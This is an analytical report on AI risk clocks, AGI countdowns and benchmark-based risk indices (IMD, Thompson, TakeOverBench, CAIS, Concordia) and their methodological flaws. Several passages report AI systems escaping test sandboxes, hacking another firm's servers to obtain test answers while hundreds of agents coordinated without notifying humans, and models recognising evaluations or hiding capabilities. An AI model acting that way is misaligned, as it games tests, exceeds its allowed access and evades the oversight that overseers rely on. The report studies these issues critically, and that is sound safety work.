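That date is worthless because small changes in the calculation give very different answers. If the average includes the months from March to early December 2026, when the hand apparently stood still, midnight moves to July 2030. If the slowdown is extended too, the hand never reaches midnight. The four speeds in the table happen to fit a curve on which the speed halves about every eight months, and on that curve the hand moves another three minutes and stops at 15 minutes to midnight. The same five readings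 support all three answers. Nothing drives the hand at a steady rate, since it moves when a few people in Lausanne decide to publish an update.

### What would turn the hand back

IMD counts on regulation to move the hand back. In *AI on the brink*, Wade told IMD's readers that he wanted a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could audit AI systems and enforce safety rules. In TIME, he also asked for “kill-switches” that would let people intervene when an AI system behaves unpredictably. No such global body exists, so by that standard it isn't surprising that the hand has only moved forward.

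The clock's design makes a backward move unlikely. Its three dimensions cover only abilities, and an ability rarely disappears once engineers have given it to a machine. Only rules and restraint can move the clock back, and they would have to outweigh any new technology from the same six months. The Bulletin's board moved the Doomsday Clock back to 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 because relations between governments had improved, even though the bombs still existed. IMD's clock has no dimension for that kind of improvement. In March 2026, IMD ended its announcement by asking whether the clock would stabilise or move closer to midnight, and didn't mention that it might move back.

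Several events in the summer and autumn of 2026 could have given IMD reasons to move the clock. Tang reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for international cooperation on the pace at which AI improves itself. In September, Amodei urged companies to slow the development of frontier models. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work permanently inside Anthropic, and Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI.

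These are only promises, as was the safety policy that Anthropic had recently loosened, but IMD counts company policies, so it has to give these promises some value.

### The signals of March 2026

The thresholds IMD named in March were agents working across organisations with little oversight, AI that plans further ahead or coordinates with other AI, and a growing role for AI in military decisions and infrastructure. Prioritising these over new models was a sensible change, although it is odd that the announcement began with four new models.

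Coordination came first. According to Tang, in July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and hacked into another AI company's servers to find the test answers. Hundreds of agents worked together on this, and none tried to notify a human. Cheating on a test hardly shows long-term planning, but IMD asked for either planning or coordination, and hundreds of agents breaking the rules together would count as coordination under almost any reading.

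OpenAI then stopped some of its work twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running AI safely. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, described most fully by the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). An agent assigned to look up information got past its sandbox's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, but it stopped training and evaluating its newest models and decided not to restart the training run involved. ChatGPT stayed online throughout.

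This incident is a weak match for IMD's first threshold. The agent crossed from one organisation's system to another's, but people noticed within twenty minutes. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a kill switch failed, which is more worrying because Wade had asked for that safeguard. By November, OpenAI had resumed training without live internet access and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

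Anthropic disclosed a closer match for “minimal human oversight.” 北京商报 reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems outside the test because of a mistake in the test setup. Neither of the two outside companies affected noticed until Anthropic warned them. Such runs were rare, but the companies' failure to notice suggests that someone has to look for these cases to find them.

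To set the clock, IMD would have to weigh the danger shown by the escapes against the restraint shown by the pauses. A company that stops its most valuable work because of a fairly minor incident is behaving more cautiously than IMD's descriptions of the industry suggest, but this company needed to stop twice in about six weeks.

The evidence from December 2026 points only toward greater danger. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete a much easier test, an attack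 on a small, weakly defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The result is good evidence that a model can pursue a goal by itself through many steps for several hours. Whether that amounts to "longer-term strategic planning" depends on what IMD means by longer-term. The result doesn't mean that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 also points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. People gave the models their goal, and the models stayed inside one simulated network, so the test provides little evidence about agents that roam across organisations.

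The military and infrastructure signal is the least useful of the three for predicting when the clock will next move, because IMD worded it as a growing role for AI. By IMD's own account, that role was already growing when it wrote the sentence, since xAI had agreed to put its Grok model on classified military networks, and Nokia and Nvidia had formed a $1 billion partnership to build AI into mobile phone networks.

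On a plain reading, the July incident crossed at least the coordination threshold, yet by early December the hand apparently hadn't moved for almost nine months, the longest stretch since the launch. IMD may think that the escapes and the pauses cancel out, or that incidents during testing don't count. More likely, it hasn't published a new assessment. It promises updates "regularly or as developments necessitate", and its last two moves came about six months apart, so the next would have been due in September. The thresholds mattered if IMD's next update opens with the July incident, but probably didn't if it opens with another list of new models.

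## What other clocks and countdowns have been made for AI?

Several other clocks compete with IMD's, most of them made by one person or a small group. Few have much standing, but some of their makers publish their scores and rules, which IMD does not do, so outsiders can check the calculations.

### Eight minutes to midnight at INHUMAIN.AI

INHUMAIN.AI is an anonymous, self-described watchdog website that focuses especially on HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company. Its clock, *The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), started at ten minutes to midnight in October 2025 and reached eight in January 2026. The makers promise an update on the first of each month, but the latest known reading is from February 2026, when the clock was still at eight minutes.

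Midnight here means a catastrophe caused by AI from which humanity may never recover. The makers' examples include mass killing by an AI system acting on its own and a permanent surveillance state. IMD's midnight is much easier to reach because it doesn't require any harm.

The makers score eight factors from 1 (minimal risk) to 10 (extreme risk) and give each a weight:

| Factor | Score | Weight |
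| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of autonomous weapons | 8 | High |
| Progress in aligning AI with human intentions | 7 | High |
| Regulation | 6 | Medium |
| Concentration of computing power | 9 | Medium |
| Share of spending that goes to safety research | 7 | High |
| Public awareness | 6 | Low |
| International cooperation | 8 | High |
| Companies' safety commitments | 5 | Medium |

The scores add up to 56 out of 80, or 70 percent, which the makers equate with 11:52 pm. The addition is correct, but it counts every factor equally and ignores the high, medium and low weights. If those weights count as 3, 2 and 1, the total is 136 out of 190, or 72 percent. Even weights of 10, 5 and 1 give only 72.5 percent, because most of the scores are close together.

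The scale has a small flaw too. No factor can score less than 1, so a world with minimal risk on all eight would still get 8 out of 80. Min-max scaling would fix this by subtracting 8 from both the score and the maximum, which changes 56 out of 80 (70 percent) to 48 out of 72 (67 percent).

The makers don't publish the rule that turns 70 percent into eight minutes to midnight. On a one-hour dial like IMD's, 70 percent would leave 18 minutes, and on a twelve-hour dial it would be 8:24 in the evening. The total is 24 points short of 80, so a rule of one minute for every three missing points would give eight. By that rule, the score in October 2025 should have been about 50, but the makers publish only past times, so readers can't test it. They may also have picked eight minutes because it looked right. The unknown rule shifts the hand by ten minutes compared with a one-hour dial, while the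 3-2-1 weights would shift it by one.

IMD's clock is also 70 percent of the way through its hour. It got there the month after INHUMAIN.AI's last known reading. But IMD's three dimensions are all abilities of AI, while none of INHUMAIN.AI's eight factors directly measures how capable AI is, so INHUMAIN.AI's total could stay at 56 even if a company released a far more powerful model. The match is probably a coincidence, or perhaps 70 percent is where people tend to set a clock when they are worried but haven't given up.

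The reasons for the moves don't fit the factors well either. The makers attribute the December 2025 move partly to the discovery of an open-source model that could help make biological weapons. They don't name the model. No factor covers biological weapons, so it's unclear which score went up.

The makers treat more public awareness as less risk, but a catastrophe caused by AI would surely make people more aware of the danger. The risk score for awareness would then fall and pull the hand away from midnight just after the event that midnight stands for. The makers have in effect defined midnight as both a catastrophe and a total of 80 points, and a catastrophe could happen without the total reaching 80.

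The page is also unreliable as a source of facts about AI. It gives safety research's share of AI spending as 0.8 percent and, a few lines later, as 0.27 percent. This roughly threefold difference makes its score of 7 for safety funding hard to take seriously. It gives the number of countries with AI laws as 41 in a banner but 14 in the text, perhaps because someone swapped the digits. In February 2026 it still gave the Doomsday Clock's setting as 90 seconds to midnight, although the Bulletin had moved it to 85 the month before. However, outsiders can find these mistakes only because the makers published their scores.

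### Thompson's last 1 percent

Alan D. Thompson's *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* tracks AI's capability, not its danger. Thompson first defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average human. He then gives a much stricter definition, in which the machine must understand the world at least as well as *any* human in practically every field and be able to act on it physically. This would include skills the average human lacks, such as surgery.

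Thompson keeps a public log of milestones, many with a percentage, but it has no rule for how many points an event earns. The countdown stood at 92 percent in March 2025, after Google released its first Gemini Robotics models, and reached 96 percent that November. The first entry at 97 percent, in January 2026, was for a partnership in which Google and Boston Dynamics planned to put Gemini into humanoid robots, although no machine had gained an ability yet. The countdown reached 98 percent in July 2026 and 99 percent in September, and was still at 99 percent in November.

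| Year | Countdown at start | Countdown at end | Points gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 39% | 64% | 25 |
| 2024 | 64% | 88% | 24 |
| 2025 | 88% | 96% | 8 |
| 2026, to November | 96% | 99% | 3 |

In 2023, people extrapolated from the log to estimate when the countdown would reach 100 percent. Thompson's page still shows four of their dates, which range from January 2025 to October 2026 and have all passed.

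Thompson's countdown has slowed more than AI itself has, because it is so close to its maximum that even a large advance can add almost nothing. In February 2024, he gave four points to Sora, an OpenAI model that makes videos from text, which is more than he has given to everything that happened in 2026.

Thompson's countdown stayed at 99 percent after several advances he recorded in autumn 2026. Researchers at Stanford and Caltech let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a humanoid robot in a kitchen that was new to it. When someone asked for medicine that was out of sight, the robot found it in a drawer and handed it over. In October, Google researchers presented a model that learned two rare languages one after the other without forgetting the first. Thompson called this kind of learning one of the last missing pieces. In November, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised robots' success rate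 at packing pastries with tongs from 5 to 100 percent, and at untying ribbon bows from 0 to 70 percent. A humanoid running it also picked and packed car parts in Mercedes-Benz plants with 96 percent success. Thompson did not move the countdown for these results because none of the tasks involved assembling something like IKEA furniture.

Thompson says the last 1 percent now requires only a single demonstration of furniture assembly. But he has already ticked furniture assembly for 2026 in his table of human abilities. The table has no tick for taste in any year, although his shortest definition of AGI requires a machine to match humans in every aspect.

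The lower percentages are not much more reliable. Thompson had tied roughly 50 percent to truthfulness, and roughly 80 percent to a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine walks into a strange house and makes a cup of coffee. The countdown passed 50 percent in 2023 and 80 percent in September 2024, but his table has no tick for either ability before 2026. In September 2026 he wrote that a new system from the robot maker Figure had fulfilled the coffee test at scale. Figure's robots had tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, but they hadn't made coffee. A month later, with the countdown at 99 percent, he marked truthfulness as achieved, partly on the grounds that the average person tells one or two lies a day.

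The countdown's endpoint has changed too. In February 2025, Thompson wrote that it would reach 100 percent as soon as humanoid robots were combined with models that handle images and sound as well as text. GPT-6 Astra in the kitchen closely resembles that combination. In October 2025, he accused a rival group, Hendrycks and colleagues, of moving the goalposts. They had published a definition of AGI that requires the abilities of a highly proficient, well-educated person but leaves out physical ones. They put GPT-5 at 58 percent, while Thompson had given 88 percent to o3, which he considers comparable. Both percentages are supposed to measure how close a model is to AGI, but each reflects its maker's definition as much as the model's abilities.

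The percentage never falls in Thompson's log, and his rules make a fall unlikely. He counts an ability once any machine has shown it, even if different abilities come from different systems. The countdown could therefore reach 100 percent without any single machine meeting his definition of AGI.

Anyone who uses the countdown as a guide to danger will also miss important events. A robot that puts together a chest of drawers would complete the countdown, but Thompson left it unchanged when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to partners in September 2026. He noted at the time that it was the first model to cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

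Thompson also has a scale for more advanced AI, *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (2024), which lists signs of artificial superintelligence and marks each as achieved, partially achieved or not achieved. He defines superintelligence as expert-level ability in practically any field. He now updates this list more often than the countdown. That is a sensible response to the countdown nearing its maximum, but it doesn't help people who know only the countdown's 99 percent figure.

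### Countdowns to a date

Some countdowns run to a specific date instead of using a dial. DitchAI's campaign page *The clock is running* counts down to 9 October 2027, the date after which, according to DitchAI, humans can no longer recover control of AI. The date comes from AI 2027, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. The scenario's security forecast rates hacking ability in hours, with more hours meaning harder tasks. It puts the leading American project at 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 in December. DitchAI places the loss of control at about 3,000 hours.

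Growing 500-fold in four months means doubling about every two weeks, so getting from 400 hours to 3,000 takes nearly three doublings, or 40 days. The forecast gives only August as the starting date, so the 40 days could end anywhere from 9 September to 9 October. DitchAI also concedes that events could unfold about five times faster or slower, which gives a range from February 2027 to late 2030.

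The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since written that things were going somewhat slower than in AI 2027. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that his revised outlook put superintelligence closer to 2034. DitchAI's date is still based on the original forecast.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, users predict when the first “weakly general” AI will appear, and hobbyists have built countdowns to the predicted date. In July 2026, the date on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 3 September 2027. A countdown linked to the live forecast can update with it, getting longer if forecasters start to expect the AI later. But the forecast is for when an AI system will pass a particular set of tests, so the countdown could reach zero without any increase in danger.

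*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, which is half a joke, gives the most precise countdown, to a particular millisecond in 2034. Its author fitted each of five measures of AI progress to a curve of the form k/(T − t) + c, which rises to infinity as the time t approaches the date T. A straight line fitted four of the measures better, including test scores and the price of using AI, so those four gave no date. The date comes only from the fifth measure, the number of research papers about “emergent” AI behaviour, which did curve upwards as the formula requires. When a reader pointed out three wrong test scores, the author corrected them, but the date stayed the same because it didn't depend on test scores.

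The author rightly concludes that the countdown tracks human excitement about AI. The same could be true of any indicator that relies on what people publish. If IMD's dashboard counts news articles, for example, it will show more risk whenever journalists become more interested in AI.

### Scores for the remaining distance

The Singularity Index measures how much of the distance to superintelligence AI has covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, presents it as an alternative to predictions by AI executives, who profit when people believe them. Experts independently score five areas of capability, and the publisher reports the median and spread of their scores. It reports governance separately, so a new law can't lower the index.

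Caruso admits that the end point is vague and that the choice of experts could bias the result. He also discloses a financial interest, because the publisher, Q16 PBC, sells the underlying analysis. Under the rules, no reading goes public until ten qualified experts have answered, yet he links to a preliminary public reading while the first full round is still being assembled. Q16 PBC (2026) later scheduled the first full cycle for October 2026, but no result seems to have appeared by early December.

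TakeOverBench, which two campaign groups launched in January 2026, is closer to a dashboard than a clock. It tracks AI test results for abilities such as hacking and long-term planning, and links them to four scenarios in which AI takes over. The planning score is based on the length of tasks that AI can complete about half the time, as measured by the research group METR. At launch, 100 percent meant tasks that take a human expert eight hours. A commenter objected that METR's own rough threshold for worrying about takeover was 40 hours, and a new scale using that figure went live on 29 January, according to PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*. The change would have lowered the score of a model that could handle four-hour tasks from 50 percent to 10 percent.

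The objection was reasonable, and the makers deserve credit for acting on it in public. Old data is a harder problem, because nobody runs every test on every new model. One TakeOverBench result, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had at one point gone 13 months without an update. A score that hasn't changed for a year may mean that AI has stopped improving at that skill, or that nobody has tested newer models on it.

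Frontier AI Watch's *Frontier AI Clock* avoids most of these problems by not giving a time. In May 2026 its reading was "High uncertainty", with a forecast window from 2027 to 2047. That reading is hard to dispute, but it doesn't seem to need a clock. A parody by mlziade (2025), *AI Taking Over Jobs Doomsday Clock*, always shows AI as six months away from taking everyone's job.

### End points and ways back

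| Indicator | End point | Latest known reading | What could move it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMD's AI Safety Clock | Uncontrolled AGI could do serious harm | 18 minutes, set in March 2026 | Regulation and restraint |
| INHUMAIN.AI's AI Doomsday Clock | Catastrophe with doubtful recovery | 8 minutes, February 2026 | Treaties, safety funding, audits, better alignment |
| Thompson's countdown | AI matches an average human, including physically | 99%, November 2026 | Only a change of mind |
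| DitchAI's countdown | Humans can't regain control | 9 October 2027 | Only a new calculation |
| Countdowns based on Metaculus | AI passes a set of tests | 3 September 2027, as of July 2026 | More doubtful forecasters |
| Singularity Index | Superintelligence | Preliminary only | Lower scores from experts, or different experts |
| TakeOverBench | AI can take over | Separate score for each ability | A new scale or a harder test |

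These end points don't have to be reached in a fixed order. A government could use fairly ordinary AI to build a permanent surveillance state, which would bring INHUMAIN.AI's clock to midnight long before anyone built AGI. Thompson's countdown could finish with a harmless robot assembling a flat-pack bookcase. The dates in September and October 2027 are close together but mark different events, since one is for passing tests and the other is for losing control of AI.

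Unusually, INHUMAIN.AI lists in advance what would turn its clock back. The list ranges from a binding treaty between the major powers to an independent audit of a single company, HUMAIN. One item sets a numerical target, that safety research receive 5 percent of all AI investment. By the page's own figures, that is about $15 billion a year, some 18 times the present amount. The target is demanding, but an outsider could tell whether the world had met it, and IMD has published no equivalent.

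Apart from the countdowns that follow forecasts, TakeOverBench is the only one of these indicators known to have moved back, and it did so because its makers changed the scale.

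## How do indices turn model tests into a risk score?

TakeOverBench reports a separate test score for each ability. Other publishers combine their results into a single number for how risky a model is. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it is much harder to tell whether the tests are relevant to catastrophe.

### Six tests and one average

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched its AI Dashboard in November 2025, with separate leaderboards for text, vision and risk. The risk leaderboard ranks models by the Risk Index, a plain average of six benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The descriptions in the table come from CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, but the last column is this report's own judgement.

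| Benchmark | What it measures | Bearing on catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | How useful the model is on biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses | Direct, since the answers could help someone start an epidemic |
| Agent Red Teaming | How well the model resists jailbreaks, meaning attempts to get around its safety rules | Depends on what the model can do once someone has got around them |
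| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy on hard academic questions | Doubtful |
| MASK | How easily pressure leads the model to give deliberately false answers | Fairly direct, since people can't supervise a system that lies to them |
| Machiavelli | Scheming and deception in text-based scenarios | Fairly direct, if the behaviour carries over from fiction |
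| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games | Weaker, since a game may reward a player for doing harm |

A risk score could reasonably include overconfidence, because an AI that is sure of a wrong answer could mislead an officer who relies on it. The Bulletin's board worries about this kind of software in nuclear command. But a wrong answer to an exam question hurts nobody, and a model could be badly calibrated on obscure academic questions and still be reliable at its actual job.

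The miscalibration test can also lower the Risk Index just because a model gets more answers right. Suppose a model always claims to be 90 percent sure but gets only 30 percent of the answers right, so its confidence is 60 points too high. Its successor also claims 90 percent but gets 85 percent right, so the gap is 5 points. On the simplest measure of miscalibration, the score has fallen by 55 points, which lowers the Risk Index by about 9. The index falls even though the successor is no better at recognising its own mistakes and, for most kinds of catastrophe, a model that knows more science is more worrying.

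Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest Risk Index at launch, 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came ninth, although it was the strongest model on nearly all general tests of capability. Newer models have since replaced both. The score is useful mainly for comparing models, because it isn't a probability and CAIS didn't say in its announcement what score would be safe enough.

Even that comparison can mislead, because good results offset bad ones in a plain average. A model could also average 33.6 by scoring 100, the worst possible result, on virology and about 20 on each of the other five tests, but few people would call the two models equally safe.

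CAIS has a clear advantage over TakeOverBench because it runs the same tests on every model itself, rather than piecing together a ranking from results that others published at different times.

The Risk Index mostly leaves out what a model is able to do. None of its six benchmarks measures whether a model can hack into a network or work alone for days. CAIS also tests coding and systems administration, but it puts those results in the text leaderboard. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out that GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2, despite being better at almost everything, because it can produce things like weapon designs that GPT-2 can't. A test of good behaviour alone could easily rate GPT-2 as the more dangerous of the two.

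The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a report card for companies, uses benchmarks from CAIS as one of its indicators and puts them under "Current Harms" rather than treating them as measures of catastrophic risk.

### Capability and safety in one number

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It scores them in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each domain, a model gets a Capability Score for what it could do and a Safety Score for how well it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or stays honest. Concordia combines the two scores into a Risk Index, in which a higher number means more risk.

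Concordia also uses MASK, and treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control. This is reasonable, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. But a model could answer every question truthfully and still do something disastrous that nobody thought to ask about.

The Safety Score also depends on which benchmarks it uses. Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, used two tests of whether models refuse harmful biology questions. On SciKnowEval, 40 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the harmful prompts, but only 15 percent of models did so on SOSBench-Bio. The two tests are supposed to measure much the same thing, so someone building an index with only one of them could make the industry look careful or reckless, depending on which they chose.

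Concordia's summary of that report doesn't give the formula that combines capability and safety, and the choice of formula can change which of two models looks more dangerous. In the invented example below, the safety shortfall is 100 minus the safety score.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 80 | 40 |
| Safety | 90 | 45 |
| Safety shortfall | 10 | 55 |
| Capability × shortfall ÷ 100 | 8 | 22 |
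| Equal average of capability and shortfall | 45 | 47.5 |
| Average with capability at 60% | 52 | 46 |

Model A is twice as capable as model B and much better behaved. If an index multiplies capability by bad behavior, B comes out almost three times as risky as A. If it averages the two with equal weights, B comes out only slightly riskier. A becomes the riskier model once capability gets more than 53 percent of the weight, so a builder could pick 50 or 55 percent without much thought and get opposite rankings.

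For misuse, multiplication makes more sense, because a criminal needs both a capable model and safeguards that fail. But the index is only as trustworthy as the safety score. If someone finds a reliable way around model A's safeguards, its shortfall goes from 10 to 100 and its index from 8 to 80, while model B's index could never go above 40.

This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The safety score describes the model as released, so it no longer applies once an attacker removes the safeguards. Concordia found that open-weight models generally matched proprietary ones in both capability and safety. A multiplied index would therefore rate the two kinds about equally risky, even though outsiders can remove the safeguards only from open-weight models. For a capable open-weight model, it might be wiser to ignore the safety score when estimating the risk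 from a determined attacker.

Concordia also compares models without a formula. Its “Risk Pareto Frontier” consists of the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Models A and B would both be on it, because A is more capable and B is less safe. The frontier doesn't show which of them is riskier, which seems right, because you can't tell from the two scores alone. In Concordia's first report, most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. They scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

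### What a 50 percent rise means

Concordia's first report found that the highest Risk Index had risen over one year by 31 percent in cyber offence, 38 percent in biological risks, 17 percent in chemical risks and 50 percent in loss of control. These are percentage changes in index points, and nobody has shown how index points correspond to levels of danger. The last figure therefore does not show that a catastrophe from loss of control had become 50 percent more likely, although many readers will take it that way.

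Percentage changes don't show which domain's score rose by the most points. A rise from 10 to 15 is 5 points, or 50 percent, while a rise from 50 to 58.5 is 8.5 points but only 17 percent.

A percentage also depends on where the scale starts. The top score on WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is useful for cyberattacks, rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in the year that Concordia examined, an increase of 28 percent. Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing would score about 25. If the index's builder subtracts those 25 points first, the same improvement is 44 percent. Both figures are correct, but they don't measure how many more computers a criminal could break into.

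If Concordia multiplies, a model's index could rise by 50 percent either because the developer made the model more capable and kept the same safeguards, or because it let the safeguards weaken. For a model with a safety score of 80, the index rises from 8 to 12 when capability goes from 40 to 60. For a model that stays at a capability of 60, the index rises from 12 to 18 when the safety score drops from 80 to 70. A regulator would want to know which change occurred, so the two underlying scores are more informative than the index.

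In cyber offence, the Risk Index rose less than some of the test scores behind it. Besides the rise on WMDP-Cyber, the top score for exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 (66 percent), and the top score on CyBench, a set of practical hacking exercises, rose from 25.0 to 40.0 (60 percent). The highest Risk Index in the domain rose by only 31 percent. Perhaps improved safeguards offset part of the gain in skill, or the models best at hacking were not the ones with the highest Risk Index.

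All four of Concordia's percentages refer to the highest index any model has reached so far. Like Thompson's countdown, this record can't go down, and it tends to rise as Concordia tests more models. It is also a poor measure of the typical model's risk. The indices for GPT and Claude models stayed low in all four domains throughout the year. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in cyber, biological and chemical risk, while Grok's index for loss of control rose sharply.

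Still, there is a good argument for watching the record, because people who want to misuse AI will choose a model that helps them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, says in its subtitle that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. If one developer in fifteen has poor safeguards, the average of all fifteen will look reassuring but won't reflect the risk of misuse. The argument is weaker for loss of control, where a company's most capable system, running on thousands of its own machines, probably matters more than a badly behaved model that hardly anyone uses.

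### Concordia's 2026 reports

Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026, released in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. A single score combining the four domains could have hidden this, because progress in some would have offset stagnation in another.

On 19 July, Concordia launched version 2.0 of its platform, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. That increase is far larger than the 17 to 50 percent in the first report. It may reflect real events, since OpenAI's models escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026. But Concordia had also just changed the tool it measures with, and the headline doesn't separate the effect of new models from the effect of the new version.

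A small drop in a model's safety score can also cause a severalfold rise in the index if the formula multiplies capability by the safety shortfall. When the score drops from 95 to 85, the shortfall goes from 5 to 15, and the index triples although the model's capability hasn't changed. The index is therefore most sensitive when safeguards are nearly perfect. That may be appropriate, since a small weakness matters more in safeguards that otherwise work, but it also means a few points of noise in the safety tests could double or halve the index.

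Statisticians who compile price indices have the same problem whenever they change the basket of goods. They usually price the old and new baskets for the same period to show how much of the change in the index comes from the new basket. Concordia could similarly publish scores for the summer's models under both versions. If the old version also shows a severalfold rise, the alarm is justified.

### Models that recognise a test

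The CAIS newsletter that ranked Claude Opus 4.5 as the safest frontier model also reported that Anthropic's own audit had found a tendency toward “evaluation awareness and dishonesty” in the model. Evaluation awareness means that a model can tell or suspects that it is being tested. CAIS was right to mention this alongside the ranking, but a plain average of six scores can't correct for it.

An invented example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could affect its score. The model does something harmful in 30 percent of situations it takes to be real, but in only 5 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the tester measures a harm rate of 10 percent. If a new version recognises 95 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to about 6 percent. The score improves by more than a third, although the model's behaviour in real use has not changed.

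The problem extends beyond one model. Fattahi's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises the report of the same name, which is backed by more than 30 countries and warns that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model might also hide what it can do, so an index that combines capability with safety could underestimate capability and overestimate safety, both of which would make the risk look smaller.

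A poor score is still strong evidence, because a model that behaves badly even when it knows somebody is watching has certainly failed. But a good score is weaker evidence than it used to be, which is a problem for a ranking because the top models' scores are the hardest to trust.

Models may also have seen the questions during training, a related problem that test makers handle better. Gray Swan, an AI security company, explains on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that it writes its own benchmarks and keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. Keeping the items private stops a model from learning the answers, but the model can still notice that the questions look like a test. To make tests more realistic, Yu and colleagues recommend basing them on real conversations between users and chatbots. This should also make the tests harder to recognise.

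### Tests that run out

Models are already close to the maximum score on some benchmarks in these indices. By late 2025, the top score on the vulnerability test that Concordia uses was 91.7, so it could rise by at most 9 percent. The top score on WMDP-Cyber could rise by at most 14 percent. Only CyBench, at 40.0, had much room to rise. As models reach the top of the easier tests, an index that still includes them will slow down even if the danger keeps growing, for the same reason that Thompson's countdown did.

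Models reach near-perfect scores on knowledge tests before other kinds of tests, and knowledge tests are the least informative about what a model can do. A model that only knows the theory might get the same score as GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, and an index made up of quizzes would then rate the two as equally dangerous.

Replacing saturated tests with harder ones changes the meaning of the index, as happened when TakeOverBench moved from 8-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks. Index makers therefore have to choose between keeping old tests, which gradually stop detecting improvements in AI, and adopting new ones, whose results they can't compare with last year's. Publishing every version with its date helps a lot. Yu and colleagues ask for this and for other details, such as the exact model settings and the instructions for any AI that grades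 the answers, since small changes in wording can alter the results.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the newest of these indices, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common methods of attack. The firm leaves the launch results unchanged in the article and keeps a separate live leaderboard, so readers can at least see how each model first scored.

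Simpler refusal tests would give a perfect safety score to a useless model that refuses everything, so in this index Artificial Analysis measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This is sensible for helping customers choose a product, which is one of the index's stated purposes, but it is less suitable as a measure of danger. Stopping a model from refusing innocent chemistry homework improves the product without making a chemical attack any less likely.

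### What a benchmark can't know

In engineering, risk is roughly the chance of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in January 2026 and found that few measure either one. In 79 percent of them, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, so an insult and a usable recipe for a pathogen could each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those cite research, industry standards or company policies to justify the distinction.

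The chance that something will go wrong in the world depends on who uses a model and what they ask it, as well as on its failure rate. Imagine two chatbots with the same benchmark score. Each receives 10 million requests a day and complies with 2 percent of the harmful ones. If one in 10,000 requests to the first chatbot is harmful, it gives 20 harmful answers a day. If the second chatbot's users make harmful requests more often, at a rate of one in 1,000, it gives 200. Yu and colleagues ran a calculation of this kind with estimates of how common harmful requests are, and found that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in estimated risk.

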